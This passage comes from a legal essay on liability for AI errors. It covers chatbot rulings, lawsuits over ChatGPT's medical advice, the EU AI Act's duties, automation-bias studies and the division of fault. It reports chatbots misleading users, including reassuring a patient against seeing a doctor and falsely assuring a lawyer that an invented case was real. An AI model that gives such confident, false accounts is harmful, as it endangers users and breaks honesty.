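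The cases differ because Riehl had a better source than Moffatt to check the chatbot against. Riehl had the document the chatbot was summarising, and a summary that contradicts its document must be wrong. Moffatt had two statements from the same company and no reason to prefer the one on the web page. If ease of checking had decided the cases, the results would have been the opposite, because Moffatt had only to click a link, while Riehl needed an hour and a half and a telephone call that most people could not have made.

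Another difference is that Air Canada was stating its own policy, on which it was the only authority, while OpenAI had no special knowledge of a lawsuit in Washington state. Air Canada could have tested its chatbot against its fare rules for very little money. It also offered the chatbot to customers deciding whether to buy a ticket, which is close to the situation covered by the Restatement's rule for businesses that supply information to guide others in a transaction. ChatGPT was a general tool, and Riehl chose what to use it for.

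*Moffatt* is a modest precedent. The law professor Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. The decision also did not depend on a disclaimer. If Air Canada had put "may make mistakes" under the chat window, its case would have been slightly better, but the customer would still have had nobody more reliable to ask than Air Canada.

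### Rulings in Germany

German courts have since gone further than the Canadian tribunal. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment business run by two doctors. Its website chatbot had described them as "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery", a title they did not hold, and a consumer organisation sued under the law on misleading business practices. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party and banned the claims, but allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

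The tribunal in *Moffatt* found a lack of reasonable care, so DLA Piper overstates that case when it sees in *Moffatt* and the Hamm case a possible trend towards holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their own websites tell customers. California's AB 316 goes part of the way towards strict liability. Under it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still bring evidence about foreseeability and comparative fault, so a company may argue that the user ignored its warnings.

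The Munich Regional Court I addressed what users ought to know about AI in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Someone who searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, received a summary beginning with "Yes". The summary associated the publisher with subscription traps and with companies to which it had no connection. None of the linked web pages made that association, and the first one listed did not mention the publisher.

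At the hearing in LG München I (2026), Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI output blindly and can compare a summary with its links. The judges accepted that this might be true but held Google liable anyway, because the chance that a reader could disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The judges added that users had no reason to check the summary because it contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The page did have a menu that opened a box of explanations about the source, but this evidently did not count as such a hint. The judges also observed that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone distrusted it and had to check every link.

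Google could answer part of this by putting a visible notice in each summary, but the comparison with headlines and the point about the feature's value would still apply. A company that offers a summary to save people from reading the links is in a weak position to blame them for not doing so.

The Munich ruling is an interim injunction, which German law grants against false statements without proof of fault, so the judges did not have to decide whether Google had been careless. Google told a news site that the case concerned narrow errors and that it planned to appeal (Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026)). Days later the Regional Court of Berlin II decided another case about AI search answers, and Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the two decisions as evidence of an emerging debate. English courts have not yet decided such a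 case. Tedone thinks a claimant there would struggle to prove serious harm to their reputation if only one person saw the falsehood and did not believe it. American suits against Microsoft and Google, listed in Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, had not settled the question either.

### Patients who sue chatbot makers

On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. He had spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure, when it ran on the GPT-4o model. According to the complaint, as reported by Quartz (2026), ChatGPT told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. He then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Winters says ChatGPT attributed six weeks of serious symptoms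 to something else and used his faith to win his trust. Long periods without moving raise the risk of clots, so by his account the advice may have contributed to the illness as well as delaying treatment.

Winters's lawyers make eight legal claims, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer protection and privacy laws, in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*. They also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesperson said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). As of August 2026, no court had ruled on the claims. The public accounts of the conversations came mostly from Winters's side, and a full log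 might show that ChatGPT also told him to see a doctor.

The parents of Sam Nelson had filed a similar suit in May, although some reports called the later one the first over medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Nelson died in 2025 at 19 after combining Xanax, kratom and alcohol. His parents allege that ChatGPT had advised him to take Xanax for the nausea that kratom was causing. OpenAI replied that he had used an earlier version, no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). On 1 June the state of Florida also sued, alleging in part that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

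OpenAI's best argument against Winters is that he had notice and worsening symptoms. In its terms, the company tells users not to treat output as a "sole source of truth or factual information", and its usage policies forbid tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. A reasonable person who kept getting dizzy for weeks would probably see a doctor whatever a chatbot told them. Winters can answer that the notice was general, while ChatGPT reassured him about his own body every time he asked. ChatGPT had also given him a rule for when to worry, and by that rule he did not yet need a doctor.

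He can also point to how OpenAI promotes its products. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it called the model its best yet for health questions. It has since introduced ChatGPT Health, which, according to Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death*, lets users upload medical records and receive personalised health advice. OpenAI says the feature is meant to support medical care, not replace it. Someone who uses it to prepare questions for an appointment is following that guidance. But a person who uploads their blood tests and asks whether to worry wants a medical judgement, which the feature encourages them to seek.

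In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), a woman had died of a blood disorder after her doctor prescribed the antibiotic Chloromycetin. The maker had warned doctors of that danger but had also promoted the drug heavily, and the California Supreme Court held that a jury could find that the promotion had cancelled out the warning. A chatbot maker might argue that the case doesn't apply because its own promotion is much milder than a drug company's sales campaign. Winters also has a problem with timing, because he used GPT-4o, an older model than the one OpenAI praised in 2025. A court would have to look at what the company was telling the public when he relied on GPT-4o. The judge in the Autopilot case let a jury consider Tesla's public statements even though nobody showed that the driver had heard them.

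### A notice that covers every answer

Suppose a chatbot gets 5 answers in every 100 wrong and shows the same notice under all of them. A user who reads the notice learns that some answers are wrong, but not which ones. If the user has time to check only 10, chosen at random, they will find half an error on average. Now suppose the chatbot instead marks 10 answers as doubtful, and 4 of the 5 errors are among them. A user who checks those 10 will find 4 errors, and only about 1% of the unmarked answers are wrong.

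The general notice therefore leaves users to either check every answer, which takes away most of the reason for using a chatbot, or trust them all. Most will trust them, especially after months of good answers. A legal rule that treats the notice as making all reliance unreasonable would hold millions of people to a standard that the companies do not expect them to meet, since few would pay for a chatbot if they had to look up every answer elsewhere.

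The companies reply that they cannot do better. OpenAI told the Georgia court that nobody can check a chatbot's output for accuracy as it appears, because the system writes each answer within seconds. That position was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now. The Munich judges thought that Google could compare a summary with the pages it was based on. Demir's experiment, described earlier, roughly halved the wrong citations in one model's output by requiring a second model to agree. Even in 2023, ChatGPT gave Riehl one specific and correct warning, that it could not open his link.

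A general notice still gives users reason to know that any particular answer may be false, so it should defeat the claim of a user who had a better source close at hand and a lot to lose, such as someone about to publish an accusation of embezzlement or someone choosing the dose of a medicine with the leaflet on the table. It should count for much less when the company is itself the best source, as Air Canada was, or when the user has no practical way of telling a good answer from a bad one. For people who represent themselves in court, it should count for more when the chatbot has invented a case, because they can check whether the case exists, than when it has misdescribed a real one, because they may not be able to recognize the mistake.

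Medical questions are the hardest to classify. The user can check a chatbot's answer by seeing a doctor, which may be free or may cost an uninsured American hundreds of dollars, and the harm from a missed clot is so great that Judge Hand's formula would nearly always require the visit. But the formula also depends on how likely the harm seems, and the chatbot's answers affect that estimate. A patient who reads several times that their symptoms are harmless will sensibly think harm less likely than a patient who has read nothing. An unchanging notice below the answers does little to correct the estimate.

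If a chatbot put warnings only on selected answers, users would start to assume that unmarked answers are safe, but in the example above one unmarked answer in 90 is still wrong. A company that started marking doubtful answers might then face legal claims over those it failed to mark, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer a single disclaimer that covers every answer.

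## Whether warnings and training change how people rely on AI

A person who has read a warning or taken a course has actual knowledge of at least some of a system's limits, so a court does not need to attribute that knowledge to them. Lawmakers often also assume that people who know the limits will rely on the system less. Researchers have tested this assumption on doctors, students and drivers, and have often found it wrong.

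### What European law asks organisations to provide

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems (or have them developed) and market them under their own name, and deployers, who use them in their work. Most of the relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or tools that read medical scans.

Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions for use with "concise, complete, correct and clear information". The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose, the accuracy users can expect, and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy. Where appropriate, providers must also state how well the system works for particular groups of people. They must also warn users of foreseeable risks to health and safety.

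A radiologist with all this information could answer most of the questions a court might ask about a tool. But Article 13 does not specify which measures of accuracy providers must give. If a provider reported only that the tool in the earlier example of 10,000 patients was "90% accurate", doctors would not know that 92% of its positive results were wrong.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers keep in mind that people may trust a system's output too readily, a tendency that the article calls automation bias.

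Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it mentions, and they found no explanation for this choice in the drafting history. They object that providers have to make overseers aware of the bias, although it arises in the deployer's workplace, which the provider does not run. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because to prove that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator would have to know the right decision, which is often unknown.

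The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". If they have reason to consider that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty resembles "reason to know" in American law because it depends on information the deployer already has.

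Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, on AI literacy, applies to every AI system that an organisation provides or uses at work, including ordinary chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 4* records that organisations originally had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers explained in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

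Organisations can choose their own methods, but the European Commission warned in guidance on the earlier wording that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions "might be ineffective and insufficient". Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises in *AI literacy* that an organisation whose staff do not understand AI may have breached a duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. It also recommends that organisations keep records of their training.

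| Article | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the AI literacy of staff and others working for them | 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Supply instructions for use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make effective human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
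| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, assign trained overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the earlier date for high-risk systems covers stand-alone uses in fields such as employment, education and migration, and the later one covers AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Medical devices belong to the second group, so a hospital that uses an AI scan reader will not have to keep the system's logs under the Act until August 2028.

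These duties will apply unevenly to the radiologist, the lawyer and the driver. The radiologist's hospital will have to comply with Articles 4 and 26. A law firm that uses a chatbot for research is a deployer, but its research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so in practice only Article 4 matters to it. Someone driving their own car, or asking a chatbot about their own dizziness, is not a deployer.

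### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested doctors who had already received the kind of training that Article 4 encourages. Its 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

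Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The markers, who did not know which group a physician was in, gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Those given flawed recommendations also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

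These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they understate the harm in the other three. If the planted errors did not affect diagnoses in the sound cases, the group given flawed advice must have picked the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Some physicians never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. On those assumptions, the errors lowered the accuracy of physicians who consulted ChatGPT by roughly 40 percentage points in the cases where the advice was wrong.

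In the trial, 20 hours of training did not make these physicians safe from bad advice. The training may still have helped, but everyone in the trial had taken the course, so there were no untrained physicians to compare them with. Every participant also had access to ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Other research suggests it can be. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below what the professionals achieved unaided.

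The language models doctors use now give wrong advice in far fewer than half of all cases, so the trial exaggerates how often a doctor would be misled. But it may understate how easily a doctor would be misled by any given error. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely makes errors, and so miss the few it does make.

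Experience seems to help more than the course did, but a large gap remains. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed an AI product was suggesting a rating on the standard scale for breast cancer risk. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

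Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The rates were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The AI product did not exist, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. Radiologists who work with a real tool for months may learn where it goes wrong.

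Training may struggle partly because people cannot feel themselves being misled. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports on 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. The AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy did not change. The students could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Under Article 14, overseers are supposed to stay aware that they may be relying too much on AI, but these students had no internal sign of when they were doing so.

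In 2026 Qazi's team tested a remedy on 72 trained physicians using the newer ChatGPT-5.1. The remedy was a cue that showed the model's general accuracy and a rating for the particular case. Physicians' scores rose by 7.6 points, about half the drop that planted errors caused in the first trial, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models. Because the cue combined the accuracy figure and the case rating, the trial does not show which one helped. The case rating seems more likely to matter, since physicians who have taken a 20-hour course already know that the model makes mistakes.

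If a model's diagnosis is wrong but the rating shown with it is reassuring, both point the physician to the same mistake. Hospitals would need to know how often the ratings are right, as well as how often the diagnoses are.

The order of work also matters, and is easy to explain. In a study described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, laypeople and physicians both deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. The researchers were surprised by how clear the effect was in experienced clinicians. Mock jurors, as described earlier, were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

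### Notices, lessons and stated confidence

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people difficult questions, including logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants answered each question alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some saw a notice advising them to verify the answer, similar to the small print under a chatbot's text box. Others saw the uncertain parts of the answer highlighted, and others got an answer that left the conclusion implicit.

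These changes made people follow wrong advice less often, but they also rejected more good advice, so they generally became no better at telling when to follow it. In some conditions, participants grew more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting an answer.

A warning can make users more cautious but less accurate if it doesn't help them identify wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a user working alone would get 60% right. A user who accepts every answer gets 90 right. If a warning makes the user reject ten answers at random and work those questions out alone, 81 of the 90 accepted answers are right and the user gets six of the other ten right, for a total of 87. If a signal instead leads the user to reject ten answers of which eight are wrong, the total is 94.

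Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high school students a text explaining how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Overall, students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. Those who had read the text did not adopt significantly fewer wrong suggestions, but they ignored more of the correct ones.

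A single text is a weak way to teach people, and a longer course with practice might work better. Chiang and Yin (2022) compared several kinds of tutorial on machine learning. The most effective was an interactive tutorial about the specific model people were about to use. It reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task, but not among those who were bad at it. People who could not solve the problem alone had no answer of their own to compare with the model's, however much they knew about its weaknesses. Members of the public who ask chatbots about law or medicine are usually in the same position.

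Expressing doubt in the answer itself has worked better. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, mainly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. They still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had a weaker effect.

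In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people usually overestimate how accurate a model's answers are. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's measured confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, unlike ChatGPT's assurance to the New York lawyer that an invented case was real.

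Explanations alone may not prevent over-reliance on AI. A 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answer linked to sources or the explanation contradicted itself. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing doctors the reasons for an AI's advice does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase their trust in wrong advice. It adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. A provider that met Article 13 by adding explanations could therefore make over-reliance worse, unless the explanations gave users something they could check.

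### What drivers learn from names, manuals and alerts

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, asked more than 2,000 American drivers about five partial automation systems, giving them little more than the names. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than about a third thought so for any other name, including "Super Cruise", the only one of the five systems that allowed hands-free driving. The survey measured first impressions, which owners may correct with experience, but it supports the judge in the Autopilot case more strongly than the expert evidence she heard about the name did.

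Drivers can forget warnings they have read. Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, with 51 people who drove the same simulated motorway three times over six weeks. One group's description of the system included problems that never occurred during the drives, and these gradually dropped out of the drivers' understanding of the system. Similarly, a driver who reads in a manual that the car may not brake for a stationary vehicle, and then drives for a year without meeting one, may well forget the warning. If so, the drivers most likely to have forgotten it are those who have used the system longest without encountering the problem.

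*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), a study by Volvo researchers, tested whether drivers act on what they know about a system's limits. On a test track, 106 drivers supervised cars that steered and controlled their speed very reliably. After about half an hour, the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the road, and the automation did not respond. Some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders from the car kept drivers watching the road and holding the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

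Those drivers had the information, were watching the road and had their hands on the wheel. They seem to have expected the car to deal with the object, and did not realise in time that it would not. The two Ford drivers in the crashes described earlier were not watching the road properly, so better alerts might have saved lives in both cases. On the Volvo track, some drivers needed a signal that the car was not going to brake, which a car can give only if it detects its own failure.

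Drivers also adapt to alerts. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They received nearly 4,000 reminders in total to pay attention. As the weeks passed, the drivers responded faster, so fewer reminders escalated, but they also did more unrelated activities in the seconds around each one. They had learned from the alerts how inattentive they could be. The study was small and had no comparison group, though McGee's 23 lockouts in three months suggest that he had learned something similar.

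### Notices, training and signals compared

These experiments tested different people on different tasks and measured the results in different ways, so the table gives only a rough ranking.

| Kind of help | Experiment | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | Bo and colleagues: advice to verify the answer | Less reliance on wrong advice, but no general improvement in knowing when to rely |
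| Training in advance | Puppart and Aru: a short text about ChatGPT | No significant fall in wrong suggestions adopted, and more correct ones ignored |
| Training in advance | Chiang and Yin: an interactive tutorial on the model in use | Less over-reliance, but only among people good at the task |
| Instructions and reminders | Victor and colleagues: system limits and reminders to watch the road | Eyes stayed on the road, but 28% of drivers still crashed |
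| Signal at the moment of decision | Kim, Liao and colleagues: doubt expressed in the answer | Fewer wrong answers accepted, and higher accuracy |
| Signal at the moment of decision | Qazi's 2026 trial: general accuracy plus a rating for each case | Diagnostic scores 7.6 points higher |

Signals about a particular answer have the best results, which fits the arithmetic above, since only they help people separate good answers from bad ones. But when Bo and colleagues tested one such signal, highlighting uncertain passages, it did little better than the notice. The quality of the signal and the way it appears probably matter as much as its timing. None of these studies compared a notice, a full course and a case-by-case signal in the same people on the same task, which would be the most useful comparison for a court or regulator.

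Training may also reduce one kind of error but not the other. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), an older study using simulated flights, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave some participants training that focused on automation bias. These participants followed fewer wrong instructions from the machine but missed just as many problems that it had failed to report. Training may therefore prompt a lawyer to check an invented citation, since the error is visible on the page. It may help less when a radiologist looks at a scan that the tool has cleared or when a driver's car shows no alarm, because nothing prompts them to check.

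### Blaming people for what training does not fix

In most of these experiments, the people who made mistakes knew that the AI could be wrong. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about this. They had actual knowledge of the system's general limits, so a court could easily find that they knew, or should have known, that the advice might be mistaken. It would be harder to decide whether they acted reasonably on that knowledge.

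The law could easily treat training as the solution to overreliance on AI. Suppose a hospital trains its doctors, keeps the records that the Bundesnetzagentur recommends, and is then sued because a doctor followed bad advice from an AI system. The training certificate protects the hospital by showing that it supported AI literacy, but it also proves that the doctor knew the risk. Because people are legally expected to use any extra knowledge they have, the course could raise the standard for the doctor without improving what the doctor does. If trained people still rely too much on AI, then under a rule that presumes otherwise, they would be blamed for a problem that training has not fixed.

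The usual reply is that negligence law can hold people to a higher standard of conduct than most of them meet. Almost every driver's attention lapses at some point, yet a driver who hits a pedestrian during a lapse is still negligent. The mammogram study gives this reply some support. Readers at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, so most of them probably had the skill to avoid the mistakes they made when it was wrong. Some of that 80%, however, must be due to the help of the correct suggestions.

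Liability may also change behaviour where information does not. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a simulated cockpit task that they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer automation bias errors. A lawsuit that may arrive years later is a much weaker incentive than having to answer to an experimenter soon after the task, and repeated fines have not stopped lawyers from submitting invented citations. Still, the experiment suggests that people can resist a machine's advice when they expect to answer for the result.

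The reply is persuasive where careful people can take a definite step. A lawyer can look up each case, a radiologist can read the scan before opening the AI's result, and a driver can leave a phone on the floor. Anyone can do these things even when tired, however they feel about the machine. A course that teaches such steps gives a court a fair basis for blaming someone who skips them. Judge Hand's formula also supports blaming them, since the burden of each step is small and easy to measure.

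The argument for holding users responsible is much less persuasive when all they could have done differently was to be less influenced. It is hard to measure how difficult it is to stay suspicious through a thousand correct answers, and many people may be unable to do it. The drivers on the Volvo test track are the most difficult case. A jury would probably find a driver careless for looking at a stationary car and not braking, and in an ordinary car that would be right. But these drivers had followed their instructions, and more than a quarter of them still crashed.

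The law also compares professionals with competent colleagues. In the mammogram study, fewer than half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were correct when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A radiologist who missed a tumour after a wrong suggestion could therefore call an expert witness to say that most good radiologists would have missed it too. A judge need not accept this defence, because *Bolam* protects practices that responsible doctors approve of, and no responsible doctor approves of being misled by a machine. But it would be odd to hold that a mistake most experts make under test conditions shows a lack of ordinary skill. It would be fairer to ask whether the radiologist followed a sensible procedure, such as reading the scan before seeing the AI's suggestion.

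The evidence therefore supports using training records to show that a user knew the system made mistakes and had learned how to check for them, but not to presume that the user could recognise a particular mistake. EU lawmakers reached a similar position when they rewrote Article 4. Organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, partly because companies found that too demanding. It would be inconsistent for a court to assume that each employee had reached a level that employers don't have to guarantee.

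## How fault is divided between the user, the employer and the maker

A user who should have known about an AI system's limits is at fault, but the maker or an employer may be at fault too. Juries usually divide the fault by percentage. In the Miami trial over Autopilot, the jury assigned 67% to the driver and 33% to Tesla. How those percentages translate into damages depends on who was hurt and which law applies.

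### What a 67% share costs

Suppose a car running on partial automation crashes and the injured driver sues the maker. The jury sets the loss at $1 million and blames the driver for 67% and the maker for 33%. The amount the driver recovers depends on the state's rule for shared fault. About ten American states, including California and New York, have a pure comparative fault rule, which deducts the claimant's share, so the driver recovers $330,000. Most other states bar a claimant whose share reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state, so the driver recovers nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia keep an older rule under which almost any fault by the claimant bars the claim.

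Under these bars, a small difference in blame can decide whether a driver recovers anything. Where the limit is 51%, a driver with $1 million in damages recovers $500,000 if 50% to blame, but nothing if 51% to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study using mock jurors, calls such thresholds "liability cliffs". Florida adopted one in 2023, four years after the crash on Card Sound Road. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and that in most states a driver with 67% of the blame would recover nothing.

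An injured bystander has done nothing wrong, so these bars don't matter, but the driver may not be able to pay. If liability is separate ("several", in legal terms), each defendant owes only its own share. If it is joint, the bystander can collect the whole loss from either defendant, who may then try to recover the other's share. The table assumes that the driver has $100,000 of insurance and nothing else.

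| Who sues | Rule | Maker pays | Driver pays | Loss left with the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Pure comparative fault | $330,000 | – | $670,000 |
| Driver | Claimant barred at 50% or 51% | $0 | – | $1,000,000 |
| Bystander | Separate liability | $330,000 | $100,000 | $570,000 |
| Bystander | Joint liability | $900,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

Many states mix the two kinds of liability. Some impose joint liability only on a defendant whose share of the blame is above a threshold such as 50%, so a maker with 33% would not be jointly liable. Florida has largely abolished joint liability, so Tesla owed only a third of the compensation in the Miami case, plus punitive damages.

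Juries have wide freedom to set the percentages. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's newer summary of the law, directs them to consider how strongly each party's conduct contributed to the harm and the nature of that conduct, including whether the party was aware of the risk. It is therefore enough for fault that a user should have known of the risk, but actual knowledge should increase the user's share. A driver whom the car has locked out 23 times deserves a larger share than one who only failed to open the manual.

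### Foreseeable misuse

Makers often blame the harm on the user's carelessness, but this argument is weak if the maker should have expected that carelessness. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a man who had been drinking drove a Mercury Cougar at more than 100 mph on tyres that were unsafe at that speed, and a tyre failed. A federal appeals court upheld a judgment against Ford, the car's maker, for failing to warn, since people who bought such a fast car could be expected to drive it fast.

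*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the same principle to AI. Developers have to design against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a user's share of fault depends on what was known or knowable about how the system behaves. A user who deliberately defeats sound safeguards can break the link between the developer and the harm, as a driver might by hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool a sensor. The maker's defence weakens once it learns that many drivers do this, because it can no longer call the trick unforeseeable.

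Foreseeability also counts against both the user and the maker. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk if it follows from how a model is built and what a user enters. On that view, a lawyer can't excuse an invented case as unforeseeable. The argument also supports a claim against the company that sold the tool, although no settled doctrine yet covers faulty legal research software. The closest sign of such a doctrine is *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court refused to dismiss product liability and negligence claims over the design of an algorithm.

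*Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, so a developer has some duty of care, but argues that this doesn't settle how to divide fault when a user gives a vague instruction and an AI agent chooses the steps. It looks for answers in older rules about people who act for others, such as independent contractors and professionals on whom clients rely. One of these rules separates an employee's small detour on the job from a "frolic" of his own. It could be stretched to treat an AI travel agent's booking of the wrong hotel as a detour, and its spending all of the user's savings on a timeshare as a frolic. But the rule depends on whose purposes the employee was serving, and it isn't obvious that a program has any purposes of its own.

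### Dangers the maker need not mention

A maker generally need not warn of a danger that is obvious or already known to the user, as Tesla argued about Autopilot. If every adult is expected to know that chatbots invent things, a chatbot company could argue that it need not warn of it.

That argument works only for dangers people know about. The judge in the Autopilot case separated the obvious danger of not watching the road from the less obvious danger of trusting the car to stop. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases may still not know that a particular research tool misses most statutes. A company that has measured such an error rate and kept it private can hardly argue that the danger was obvious.

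An obvious danger does not excuse a bad design either. Paul Micallef, who operated a printing press in New York, was removing specks from the turning plate with a piece of plastic when the press drew in the plastic and his hand. Printers customarily did this without stopping the press because restarting it took hours. Micallef knew the risk, and New York law then barred claims over obvious dangers. In *Micallef v. Miehle* (1976), the state's highest court abandoned that rule. It held that the maker had to take reasonable care to design a safe press, and that Micallef's knowledge of the danger mattered only in deciding whether he had been careful enough himself.

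Many people who use AI at work are in a position similar to Micallef's. They know the tool makes mistakes but skip the checks because checking everything would use up the time the tool is supposed to save. The obvious remedy for Micallef was a guard on the press, but it was not up to him to install one.

### The employer

An employer is liable for an employee's negligence in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Forbidding the conduct does not usually help. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, against the company's written instructions, and the company was still liable because he was doing its work, badly. A firm that bans chatbots is in much the same position when an employee uses one to write a client's letter. (Judges took a similar view of a firm's AI ban when they sanctioned lawyers for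 invented citations.)

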